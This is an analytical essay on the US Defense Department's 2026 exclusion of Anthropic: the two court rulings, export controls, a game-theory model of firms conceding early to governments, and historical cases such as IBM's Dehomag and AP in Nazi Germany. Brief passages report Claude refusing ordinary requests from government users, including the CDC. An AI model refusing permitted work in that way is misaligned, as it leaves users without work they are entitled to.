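Michael signed the department's written justification, a four-page memo, on Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the risk had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and told him, "I think we are very close here."

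The email is awkward for the government because better contract language would hardly have reassured Michael if he believed that Anthropic might sabotage military software. The email is easier to explain if the designation was partly a way to get a better deal.

### What rival developers accepted

Elon Musk's xAI had agreed in February to let the department use its Grok model for any lawful purpose on classified systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Hegseth's post. Its contract also allowed all lawful purposes, but cited existing law and department policy on surveillance and on human control of weapons. After criticism from users and staff, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

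OpenAI presented these terms as protecting much the same principles as Anthropic's. Amodei disagreed, and in a memo to employees he called the deal's safety measures "safety theater". OpenAI was a competitor that had just gained from Anthropic's exclusion, so his view deserves some skepticism. But the terms did differ, because Anthropic wanted to forbid two uses whether or not they were legal, while OpenAI's terms depended much more on what the law allowed.

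The department therefore had other suppliers willing to accept its terms when it designated Anthropic. That supports Hegseth's claim that he was not asking for anything unusual, but it also means he could have bought from those suppliers without designating Anthropic.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth used two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

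Congress passed the older law, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, in 2010 because it feared that foreign powers could plant flaws in military computer systems. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. The secretary may keep a supplier that poses this risk out of sensitive military systems. He must first decide in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and tell Congress which ones he considered. Companies can challenge a designation under this law in an ordinary district court.

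The newer law, section 4713 of Title 41, dates from 2018 and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation. The government must normally warn a supplier and hear its reply before excluding it, but an agency head can delay these steps for an urgent national security reason. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review an exclusion under this law.

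A supplier that is neither hostile nor secretive fits the 2018 definition more easily than the 2010 one. This partly explains why the two courts ruled differently, but not why they disagreed about free speech.

### Judge Lin's rulings

On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors and the designation under the 2010 law. Her injunction left the department free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

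By the time Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August, the government had abandoned its most alarming claim. Anthropic had submitted evidence that a model on the department's systems does not change and that the company cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The department and its cloud providers also test each new model before using it. The government offered no contrary evidence and instead argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version. It conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are hard to inspect, and its remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was that it did not trust the company.

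Lin ruled that distrusting a supplier because it openly disagreed did not make the supplier an "adversary" that might sabotage its own product. In her view, the 2010 law was aimed at hidden attacks, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also found that the department had skipped required steps. Its letters to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures. Its rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

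Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors was the easiest issue, because the government conceded that no statute authorised it. The government's lawyers asked Lin to assume that Hegseth had not meant what he wrote. She declined, noting that he had never withdrawn the ban and that the department could enforce it quietly by not renewing contracts.

On free speech, Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She relied on the insults in the two posts and on the complaints about the press in Michael's memo. She also noted that the two restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone raising a security concern. The government replied that it would have reached the same decision if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly, but Lin was not persuaded. At the hearing, a government lawyer would not say whether it would be unconstitutional to cancel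 a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

Lin rejected Anthropic's separate argument that Trump had no power to issue his order, because the company had not shown which limit on presidential power he had broken. She blocked the order because it was retaliation and because the agencies had given Anthropic no hearing.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control over how the military obtained AI while the United States was fighting Iran.

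On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

The main question about the statute was what it means for a supplier to "manipulate" a product. The majority read the word to cover more than hostile interference, although its place at the end of a list that starts with sabotage could support the narrower reading. Anthropic trains Claude not to do certain tasks, and these restrictions had blocked requests from government users more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad. The judges held that the department could reasonably doubt that Claude would work as needed, and that the law covered this risk.

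The two courts drew different conclusions from some of the same incidents. Lin described how Claude had refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem. Michael's evidence was that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software contractor, had questioned the use of Claude in the operation abroad. Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object.

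The wording gives the majority some support. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary" in 2010, and it attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list. But the broad reading has no obvious limit, since every software company designs its product to do some things and not others, and every leading AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyers argue that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary in key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns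 of uncertainty for other contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

On free speech, the majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for supporting stricter regulation of AI. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this view, because he made the threat before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the contract term, without asking the company to stop criticising the department. But Michael's memo listed the company's behaviour in the press among the things that had raised the risk, which is hard to explain if only the contract mattered. The refusal probably explains why the department dropped Anthropic as a supplier, but anger at the company's public criticism better explains why the president and Hegseth went so much further.

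The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic should have had a hearing before the department acted. The majority thought it enough that the department had notified the company promptly and let it contest the decision afterwards. Lin saw no emergency that justified acting first. She cited the D.C. Circuit's own August ruling about Hesai, a Chinese technology company, in which the court said that the government must normally let a company respond before labelling it a Chinese military company.

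Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she believed Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach". Republican presidents appointed all three judges, Henderson, Katsas and Rao, so the split was not simply along party lines.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the rehearing. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is a small number to rely on.

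For now, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands, so the Defense Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Lin's judgment lets those contractors use Claude for their other business and bars civilian agencies from enforcing Trump's order.

### The export controls in June

While both lawsuits were under way, the Commerce Department's order requiring licences for foreign users kept Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline for everyone from 12 to 30 June. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also affected users in California, including foreign employees of American companies.

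The government had a plausible security interest in these models. Anthropic had briefed senior officials on the first Mythos model before letting outsiders use it, because it considered the model so powerful in cybersecurity. But the government had also been keen to use the model. Amodei discussed possible cooperation with White House officials in April, and news reports around that time said the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. Lin saw this as further evidence that officials did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur.

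The timing alone does not show that the export order was a punishment for the contract dispute. The Commerce Department has its own duties, and it is reasonable to control a model that can help attackers break into computers. Still, other developers could see how quickly the order had worked, and they would remember it even if the department had acted only for security reasons.

An export order is also harder to fight than a designation. The Export Control Reform Act exempts these decisions from the law that courts usually use to review government agencies, so a company is left mainly with constitutional claims. Deliberately breaking the rules is a crime. Anthropic took more than two weeks to win its first injunction against the February measures, and the export order lasted only 18 days.

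### What the measures cost Anthropic

In court, Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 per cent, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

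These figures come from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to make the harm look large. The government pointed out that the company's revenue and valuation had risen in the following months. Lin gave this little weight, because by then her injunction had suspended most of the measures. That is a fair answer, but it also means that nobody knows how much the company would have lost had the measures stayed fully in force. The estimate before the court was a forecast of the harm if they took full effect, whereas Defense News later reported Anthropic as saying that the designation had already cost it billions in lost business.

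The effect on other companies is harder to estimate. Trade associations told Lin that their members had seen contracts cancelled and partnerships frozen, and feared the same treatment without any findings or a hearing. A company with that fear may accept a term it would otherwise have refused, and estimates of Anthropic's losses would not include that effect.

### The four questions applied to each measure

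The government used several powers, and they do equally badly on none of the four questions from the first section.

| Measure | Based on public law? | Open to court review? | Equal treatment? | Could the firm bear refusing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" terms, January | Yes, as a buyer's choice | To a limited extent | Yes, for all AI contracts | Yes, it would lose a contract |
| Threat to use the Defense Production Act | Unsettled | No, there was no order | No | Unclear |
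| Trump's order to all agencies | He cited no statute | Yes, blocked | No | Probably, at a high cost |
| Ban on dealings with military contractors | No, as the government conceded | Yes, blocked | No | Perhaps not |
| Designation under the 2010 law | Not on these facts, Lin ruled | Yes, struck down | No | Probably |
| Exclusion under the 2018 law | Yes, by two votes to one | Yes, upheld so far | Disputed | Probably |
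| Export licence order, June | Yes | Only narrowly | It covered one developer's models | No, refusal could be a crime |

The January terms were ordinary purchasing terms. Hegseth published his policy and applied it to every AI supplier, and a company that disliked it could stop selling to the department. If the government had simply ended Anthropic's contract on 27 February, there would be little reason to call the case an attempt to make a company subservient.

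The ban on dealings with contractors is at the other extreme. It had no legal basis, applied to one company, and covered business unrelated to the military. It could have put Anthropic out of business if the company's cloud providers had obeyed it.

The exclusion under the 2018 law is the hardest to judge. The department would presumably say it treated suppliers equally, since it would have excluded any company that refused the same term. But the majority also relied on the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude. Rival models have built-in restrictions too, so if these are the danger, the department should have been as worried about its other suppliers. Ending the contract would have dealt with most of the problem if the real reason was the refused term. The government answers that Claude could still have reached its systems through subcontractors. Lin noted that Michael never mentioned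 this concern in his memo, and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontractors.

Anthropic kept its two restrictions, so it was not subservient in this dispute. It could hold out partly because it had a great deal of other revenue and because a court acted within weeks. A smaller developer that depended on defence contracts might have accepted the terms on 27 February, in which case there would have been no lawsuit and no published emails.

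### Who should limit military use

Supporters of the government argue that elected officials and the people they appoint should decide how the country fights. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. It accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company becoming part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Katsas also raised the practical danger that a model with too many restrictions could stop working during an operation and cause it to fail.

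This is a strong argument. A soldier should not have to wonder whether a supplier approves of the mission, and no army could sensibly accept the real-time calls for permission that Michael describes. The argument would also apply to a supplier with very different views from Anthropic's. Someone who welcomes one company's ban on autonomous weapons might object if another company refused to let its software help defend an ally.

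Anthropic replies that it claimed no power over military decisions. It offered a product for some uses and not others, and the department was free to buy something else. Suppliers often sell on limited terms, particularly when they think a product is unsafe for a certain job, and they know things about the product that the buyer does not. An aircraft maker that says its plane cannot land safely on a short runway is not setting military policy. This comparison works well for autonomous weapons, where Anthropic's objection was largely about reliability, but less well for mass surveillance, where the company also had a moral objection that would remain even if Claude performed perfectly.

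The freedom to buy elsewhere matters less once a product is deeply embedded. The department gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests Claude is hard to replace. A supplier that waited until the military depended on it and then added new limits would have real power over policy. Anthropic had not done that. Its two restrictions were in place from the beginning, and the department asked for the change. A buyer could avoid that risk from any supplier by settling the terms early and keeping a second supplier ready.

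Someone can fully accept the government's argument about military decisions and still reject what it did on 27 February. The government's right to choose its suppliers does not include a right to ruin the ones it rejects. Lin similarly distinguished the government as a customer, which has wide freedom, from the government as a sovereign that uses its power over third parties to make an example of someone. Neither the Treasury's use of Claude nor a contractor's private business had anything to do with whether a general could rely on Claude in battle.

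Neither side has a good answer to what "lawful" should mean. The phrase "any lawful use" protects the public only as well as the law does. American agencies can buy records of people's movements from data brokers without a warrant, and an AI model could combine these records into a profile of almost anyone. Department policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but a defence secretary can rewrite that policy. The department's own lawyers also make the first decision about what is lawful, often in secret.

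Congress could settle much of this by statute. It could require a warrant before an agency uses AI for bulk analysis of purchased data about Americans, and specify which decisions to kill must be made by a person. These limits would apply to the department and to every supplier's model, and a new chief executive could not drop them in a negotiation. Companies could then agree to "any lawful use" much more safely. But Congress is slow, and the president can veto its bills. Until it acts, the limits depend on department policy and on what each supplier will sell, and the government's treatment of Anthropic may discourage companies from insisting on stricter terms.

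## Why a firm may cooperate before it is ordered to

Other AI companies saw what Anthropic lost by refusing, and some may decide they would lose less by giving officials part of what they want before any order arrives. A small model illustrates when that decision makes sense. All its numbers are invented.

### The price of giving way early

Suppose a company fears that the government will make a harsh demand, such as continuous access to its users' messages. If the company does nothing, the chance of the demand is q. A smaller concession now, such as volunteering some records, would cost the company c and lower that chance to r.

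If the demand comes, the company can comply at a cost of D, or refuse. Refusing brings a punishment P with probability s, so it costs sP on average. The company will choose the cheaper option, and its loss is the smaller of D and sP, written min(D, sP). Its expected loss is q × min(D, sP) if it waits and c + r × min(D, sP) if it concedes. So it concedes early when

c < (q − r) × min(D, sP)

Suppose c = 2, q = 0.5, r = 0.2, D = 10, P = 30 and s = 0.5, with costs in millions of dollars. Refusing the demand would cost the company 15 on average and complying would cost 10, so it would comply. The right-hand side of the formula is 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is more than c, so the company concedes early.

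Now suppose that reliable courts block most unlawful punishments, so s falls to 0.2. Refusing then costs only 6 on average, and the right-hand side falls to 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. That is less than 2, so the company keeps its records, even though officials are as likely as before to make the demand and the punishment they threaten is just as large.

With these numbers, the company refuses the demand when s is below about 0.33, but it stops making early concessions only when s is below about 0.22. Between those values, a company that is ready to fight an order in court will still concede something to avoid receiving one. If legal fees add a cost of 1 even when the company wins, refusal costs 7 instead of 6, and the early concession is worthwhile again because 2.1 exceeds 2. To prevent early concessions, a court therefore has to be quick and affordable as well as independent.

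The cost c covers only the company's own losses, so it may be close to zero even when volunteering a customer's records harms the customer badly. If c is 0.1, the company will concede even when the chance of punishment is only 2 per cent. Companies that fear punishment are therefore likely to give up their users' interests before their own.

### When a rival will accept

A company also has to think about its competitors. Suppose the government asks two rival companies for the same concession. Each cell in the table gives one company's result first and its rival's second.

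| | Rival refuses | Rival accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Company refuses | 0, 0 | −8, +2 |
| Company accepts | +2, −8 | −3, −3 |

If the rival refuses, the company gains 2 by accepting, perhaps by winning the rival's government contracts, and nothing by refusing. If the rival accepts, the company loses 3 by accepting and 8 by refusing. The company therefore does better by accepting in either case, and so does the rival. Both accept and lose 3, although they would have lost nothing if both had refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

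The outcome can change if a company that accepts alone loses 1 instead of gaining 2, perhaps because its customers leave or the law stops officials from giving it the other company's contracts. Joint refusal is then stable, because neither company gains by accepting alone. Joint acceptance is also stable, because neither wants to refuse alone and lose 8. A company would need to think its rival at least five-sixths likely to refuse before refusing became the better choice. Few executives are that sure of a competitor, particularly when a gag order stops the two from discussing the request. If courts also cut the loss from refusing alone to 2, refusing would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

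Companies have another reason to let someone else refuse first. When a refusal reaches a court, every company learns how likely punishment really is, but the company that refused bears the consequences. Leicht argues in *Locked Down*, an essay on government control of AI, that American developers agree to official requests with no law behind them because they are "scared of prompting overreach", and that they never test whether the government would follow through. If so, they may go on overestimating the likelihood of punishment for years.

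### Why a threat needs a promise

A concession is worth making only if officials will then leave the company alone. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military threats, that the power to hurt works best when nobody has to use it. The victim must expect to be hurt if it refuses and spared if it complies. Successful threats therefore leave little evidence, so counting seizures understates the pressure on German firms under the Nazis.

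The promise is harder to make believable than the threat. In *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the same book, Schelling considers an army that tells its enemy to move back a mile or be shot. The enemy cannot know that the army won't then demand a second mile. An order to stay put has a natural limit, but "cooperate" is "inexact and open-ended". When a company cooperates early, the government doesn't have to define what it wants, because the company works out what to offer.

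In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro surveyed Americans about an imaginary dispute with China, varying China's power and whether it had shown restraint in the past when others complied. More power made China's threats more believable and its promises of restraint less so, while a record of restraint made the promises more believable. Respondents were more willing to accept China's demands when they believed both the threats and the promises. Members of the public answering questions about a foreign power are in a very different position from executives facing their own government, but the same logic applies. A government that keeps punishing companies after they comply gives others less reason to concede.

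States often defy threats from much stronger opponents. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a book on nuclear diplomacy, reports that American threats have succeeded between 18 and 31 per cent of the time, depending on how one counts. Companies probably give way more often than states, since they cannot fight back and usually cannot leave. The figures also leave out targets that gave way before they were threatened.

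Cebul and colleagues argue that targets show such defiance when they expect intolerable demands whatever they do. In the model, this means that r equals q, so conceding does not make further demands less likely. Sechser, another political scientist, argues instead that weak states resist to look tough and discourage later demands. That suggests conceding makes further demands more likely, so r is higher than q.

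When r is higher than q, an early concession never reduces the company's expected loss from the harsh demand. Suppose r is 0.6 in the first example instead of 0.2. The company loses 2 by making the concession, and its expected loss from the harsh demand rises from 5 to 6. Its total expected loss is then 8, compared with 5 if it doesn't concede. Even without the loss of 2, conceding would leave it worse off.

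The historian Timothy Snyder writes in *Resist Authoritarianism by Refusing to Obey in Advance*, the opening chapter of his 2017 book *On Tyranny*, that a citizen who adapts to a repressive government before it asks is "teaching power what it can do". The government may not have known that people would accept a measure until they volunteered for it. A concession can also reveal facts that lead to further demands. *When Do Threats Work?* notes that targets fear giving away new information and so inviting new threats. A company that hands over one set of records shows officials what else it keeps. If it builds a tool to search those records, the next request becomes easier to fulfil and harder to refuse.

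Snyder's evidence does not show that concessions usually have this effect. His strongest example is Austria in 1938, where ordinary people's readiness to join in persecuting Jews showed the Nazi leaders how far they could go. But many of those people were stealing their neighbours' property, so greed may explain their conduct just as well as obedience does. He also cites Stanley Milgram's experiment of 1961, in which volunteers followed a researcher's instructions to give strangers what they thought were severe electric shocks. That is better evidence about obeying orders than about anticipating them. Snyder offers no cases in which a small concession satisfied a ruler, and historians would have trouble finding them, because nothing further happened.

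A company can make further demands less likely by conceding only up to an obvious line. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’*, a summary of another of Schelling's books, gives the example of soldiers retreating through a city. If they stop at an arbitrary street, the enemy will expect them to retreat again, but it may not if they stop at the only river. Releasing messages only with a judge's warrant is such a line, but helping with "serious" requests is not, because officials can always describe the next request as serious.

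### Money sunk in fixed plant

The model left out a firm's option to leave the country. Raymond Vernon, an economist who studied multinational companies, showed in 1971 why leaving gets harder over time. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains his theory. A mining company that has not yet invested can choose among several countries, so a government has to offer it good terms. Once the company has dug the mine, it cannot move the mine, and its assets become "hostages". The government can then raise taxes, add conditions or seize the mine. Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" because the original terms go out of date.

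In the model, leaving gives the company a third way to respond to the harsh demand. Suppose leaving would cost it 4 before it builds anything. In the first example, the most it can lose from the demand is then 4 instead of 10, so its expected loss is only 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, and it makes no early concession. If leaving costs 40 once it has built its plant, it would comply with the demand instead, so the early concession becomes worthwhile even though the government has made no new threat.

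AI depends on a great deal of fixed infrastructure. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) describes the boom as an infrastructure project as well as a software one. West (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, 71 per cent more than a year earlier. They expected to spend about $700 billion over the full year. A data centre, like a mine, is very hard to move, although its owner can ship the chips elsewhere.

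But Vernon's theory works less well outside mining and oil. Eden and colleagues report much weaker support for it in manufacturing, especially in high technology, where a government that wants the next product has reason to treat the company well. In Mexico, foreign carmakers were weakest when they first wanted access to the market, and grew stronger as local suppliers came to depend on them. Even in mining, preparation made a difference. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott, which had built alliances inside and outside the country, recovered nearly the full value of its investment. Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, got nothing.

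An AI company resembles both the copper miners and the carmakers, because a government can seize a data centre but still needs the developer to keep improving the model. The theory therefore fits companies that own data centres better than developers that rent them and could rent elsewhere.

Vernon wrote mainly about foreign investors, but the largest American technology companies have many of their facilities at home. In *The realist adjusts the sails*, Eden (2000) finds that Vernon's last book, published in 1998, describes a similar problem at home. Governments of rich countries were asking more of the multinationals within their borders, and Vernon imagined them saying, "What have you done for me lately?"

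### Why vague threats work

Perry Link, an American scholar of Chinese literature, argued in a 2002 essay republished by ChinaFile that vagueness makes censorship in China more effective. Schelling had thought almost the opposite about threats, that they work best when the victim knows what would satisfy the person making them. Link compared the Chinese government to a giant anaconda coiled in a chandelier, which seldom moves and whose silent message to everyone below is "You yourself decide". The Soviet Union published handbooks of forbidden phrases, but China left writers and editors to judge the risk for themselves.

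Link argued that vague accusations help a government in several ways. They frighten more people, because anyone might be guilty, and they lead each person to give up a wider range of activities. During an interrogation, suspects who don't know the charge may confess to things the police have not discovered. Vague rules that many people break also let officials punish whomever they like while claiming to enforce the law. Link knew of a young professor in the United States who studied the Tang dynasty, which ended in 907. After other scholars were arrested, she cancelled a research trip to China because she had no idea what was dangerous, though she did not think her own subject was.

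Schelling and Link are each right about a different kind of demand. A vague threat is enough to make a publisher avoid a subject or a developer soften a chatbot's answers, because keeping quiet is easy and doesn't require precise instructions. It would not get a phone company to build a particular interface for the police, because the company would not know what to build. Link himself observed that Chinese officials became unusually specific when they wanted a specific result. A threat can also be too vague to work, because a company that might be punished for almost anything gains little by giving up any one activity.

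In 2024 Link told the Taipei Times that self-censorship begins in fear and then becomes "naturalized". An editor who has avoided a subject for ten years may no longer see it as a risk, or even think about it. The model does not apply to such an editor, because he is not weighing one risk against another. Better courts might not change his behaviour for a long time.

### Profit, ambition and belief

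People also help governments because they want to. *Working Towards the Führer* (Kershaw, 1993) takes its title from a February 1934 speech by Werner Willikens, a senior official in the German food ministry. Willikens said that Hitler could hardly dictate everything he intended, and that "it is the duty of everybody to try to work towards the Führer". He added that anyone who made mistakes would soon notice, while those who guessed correctly would one day see the law confirm what they had done.

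Kershaw used the phrase to explain how Nazi policy grew more extreme although Hitler issued few clear instructions on domestic affairs. Hitler set broad aims, and officials competed to carry them out. People with no interest in Nazi ideas could also advance these aims. Kershaw's examples include a shopkeeper who ruined a competitor by questioning his "Aryan" ancestry, and business leaders who wanted to profit from rearmament and slave labour.

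In the model, such people have a negative c because they gain from the concession itself, so they will make it even when q, r and s are all zero. Reliable courts stopped the frightened company from conceding, but they would have no effect on these people unless judges could forbid the cooperation.

Kershaw's idea explains how a regime gets its way better than it explains why a particular company helped, because he counts people as working towards Hitler if their actions served Hitler's goals, whatever their reasons. He also ties the idea to a movement built on personal devotion to its leader and thinks it does not fit Stalin's Soviet Union, so it may not fit every government that attracts eager volunteers. By contrast, Protect Democracy's *What is anticipatory obedience?* (2026) traces obedience in advance mainly to fear, but early cooperation also includes firms that help willingly.

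### Telling fear from other motives

Suppose a cloud company stops serving a human rights group a week after a minister criticises the group. The company says the group broke its rules. It may have feared the minister or wanted a government contract, or its managers may have disliked the group all along.

The date of the decision is the easiest evidence to find. As with the tax audit, a decision made before the speech is unlikely to be a response to it. If the company takes the group back after the minister leaves office, fear becomes a more likely explanation, although a company that had hoped for contracts and no longer expected them would do the same. Timing can also mislead. Libya agreed to give up its nuclear programme in 2003, soon after the invasion of Iraq, and many people concluded that fear of invasion had been enough to persuade it. *When Do Threats Work?* argues that the invasion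 also made Libya's leader more suspicious, and that he agreed only after long efforts to reassure him.

A company that gives up a well-paying customer and receives nothing in return was probably not acting for money, though it may have hoped for a reward later. The loss is less useful for telling fear from conviction, because people make sacrifices out of either. The company's earlier conduct is a better guide. If its managers had objected to the customer before any minister was paying attention, they probably acted from conviction.

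Internal documents can settle the matter when they date from the time and the writer had no reason to impress an outsider. Examples include the German industrialist's 1938 note about expropriation and the recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings that American forces captured in 2003. *When Do Threats Work?* uses the recordings to show that he had come to believe sanctions would continue whether or not he admitted weapons inspectors. But frightened executives may avoid writing anything down, and some may not admit their fear even to themselves. In such cases, a gap between what people say in private and what they publish is useful evidence. Link cites an American lawyer who found that Western businesspeople privately described China's economy as corrupt and full of bad loans, but wrote bland and optimistic reports about it.

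Companies that the minister could not hurt are also a useful comparison. If foreign cloud providers with no local licences or contracts dropped the group in the same week, perhaps the group had broken a common rule. If only companies with applications before the ministry dropped it, fear or hope of favours is more likely. The comparison can mislead if the companies are poorly chosen. A provider with no business in the country today may hope to enter it next year, and Link observed that for every person the Chinese authorities threaten, many more hear about it and censor themselves.

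Firms often have more than one motive for cooperating. Leicht believes that American AI developers cooperate partly because they fear what the government would otherwise do and partly because they are alarmed by their own products. When motives combine, it can be impossible to say which one decided the matter. When courts are reliable, the company in the model's example would not make a concession costing 2 to avoid an expected loss of 1.8. If officials also offer it a small contract worth 0.5, the net cost falls to 1.5 and the company makes the concession, although neither the threat nor the contract would have been enough alone.

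## Cases of early cooperation and what the firms got for it

A company that gives in to a government early usually hopes to keep something, such as a licence, a market or the freedom to make its own decisions. There have been enough cases since 1933 to compare what companies gave up with what they kept.

### German donors in 1933

On 20 February 1933, three weeks after Hitler became chancellor and two weeks before an election, Göring invited about two dozen business leaders to his official residence in Berlin. Hitler told them that private enterprise could not survive under democracy. Göring added that the election would surely be the last for ten years, and probably for a hundred. Schacht, who would soon run the central bank again, then asked for 3 million marks. Records that prosecutors later used at Nuremberg show gifts of about 2 million. IG Farben gave the most, and the radio maker Telefunken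 also contributed.

Nobody at the meeting threatened the guests. Most had preferred other parties, and they hoped for protection from communists and trade unions and for some influence over economic policy. They got the protection when the government destroyed the unions in May, but they got little influence. On 1 April a Nazi official and his men entered the offices of the national industry association, which the steelmaker Gustav Krupp chaired, and forced out its managing director and its Jewish staff.

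In June 1933 Krupp helped set up the Adolf Hitler Fund. He hoped one regular payment would end the constant requests from local party branches. Companies paid the fund a share of their wage bill every year, and by 1945 they had paid roughly 700 million marks. Contributions were voluntary only in name. The first gifts had shown the party that industry would pay, much as Snyder's account of obedience in advance would predict. But the party needed money badly then and would probably have demanded it anyway.

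### The Associated Press in Berlin

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, had a German subsidiary that sold photographs to newspapers. By 1935 the Nazi regime was applying its Editors' Law to photo agencies. The law kept Jews out of journalism and forbade editors to publish anything that might weaken Germany. Two competitors, Keystone and Wide World Photos, gave up their German businesses. AP dismissed its Jewish employees and stayed, which made it the only Western photo agency in the country until the United States entered the war in December 1941.

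In 2016 the German historian Harriet Scharnberg published a study of what AP had accepted in return. Photographers at AP's German subsidiary worked under the propaganda ministry's rules, and one of them, Franz Roth, also belonged to an SS propaganda unit. The Nazis used AP pictures in antisemitic brochures. In the summer of 1941 German troops entered Lviv, where the Soviet secret police had just murdered thousands of prisoners and where mobs then killed thousands of Jews. Scharnberg found that AP supplied American newspapers with photographs of the prisoners' bodies but not of the pogrom.

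AP denied that it had deliberately collaborated. In its own 2017 review, it argued that staying had let it tell the world about a dangerous regime. It also conceded that it should have protested when the Nazis used its photographs for propaganda, and should not have employed photographers with active political loyalties. AP's defence is stronger for its written reporting than for its pictures. Its bureau chief, Louis Lochner, won a Pulitzer Prize in 1939. A reporter can hint at what the censor has removed, but an American who saw the Lviv photographs could not know what was missing. AP kept its bureau for six years but lost control over who took its photographs and what they showed.

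### IBM's German subsidiary

IBM owned about 90 per cent of Dehomag, a German company that leased out machines for sorting punched cards. Dehomag won the contract to process the 1933 census in Prussia, and its machines also processed the national census of 1939, which asked about Jewish grandparents. Its manager, Willy Heidinger, helped willingly, and in a 1934 speech he compared the company to a doctor examining every cell of the German nation.

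IBM mainly worried that the regime would turn against a foreign-owned company. Currency controls kept most of Dehomag's profits in Germany, so IBM reinvested them there and had more to lose each year, as in Vernon's mining example. Thomas Watson, IBM's president, accepted a German medal in 1937. When he returned it in June 1940, Heidinger and his allies tried to end American control of the subsidiary. They failed, but after the United States entered the war the German government put a custodian in charge. IBM recovered the company after 1945, along with profits that had built up in its absence.

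Edwin Black, an American journalist, argued in *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001) that IBM's New York office knew how the regime was using its machines and that the machines greatly sped up the persecution of Jews. He reasons that Dehomag had to understand each customer's work because it leased and serviced the machines and supplied the cards. IBM replied that it had few records from the period and that the Nazis had controlled its German operations. That answer is weak for the years before the war, when Watson followed the subsidiary's business closely.

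Black's larger claim about the effect of the machines is less secure. He contrasts the Netherlands, where the Germans had good punched-card data and killed about three-quarters of the Jews, with France, where they killed about a quarter. But the two countries also differed in geography, policing and the form of occupation. The historian Michael Allen pointed out that the SS did much of its work with handwritten files, and that its attempt to use punched cards across the concentration camps came late. IBM's cooperation was wrong whether or not it was decisive, and it did not prevent the attempt to take the company away from it.

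### Telegrams and telephone records

In August 1945, US Army officers asked the three main international telegraph companies for copies of foreign messages. Wartime censorship was ending, and a 1934 law made it a crime to disclose telegrams without authority. According to the Senate's Church Committee, which investigated in 1975, an ITT executive refused at first. Western Union agreed to cooperate unless the attorney general found the plan illegal. The officers then went back to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company to refuse. ITT accepted, and so did RCA. The officers had put the companies in the prisoner's dilemma described in the previous section.

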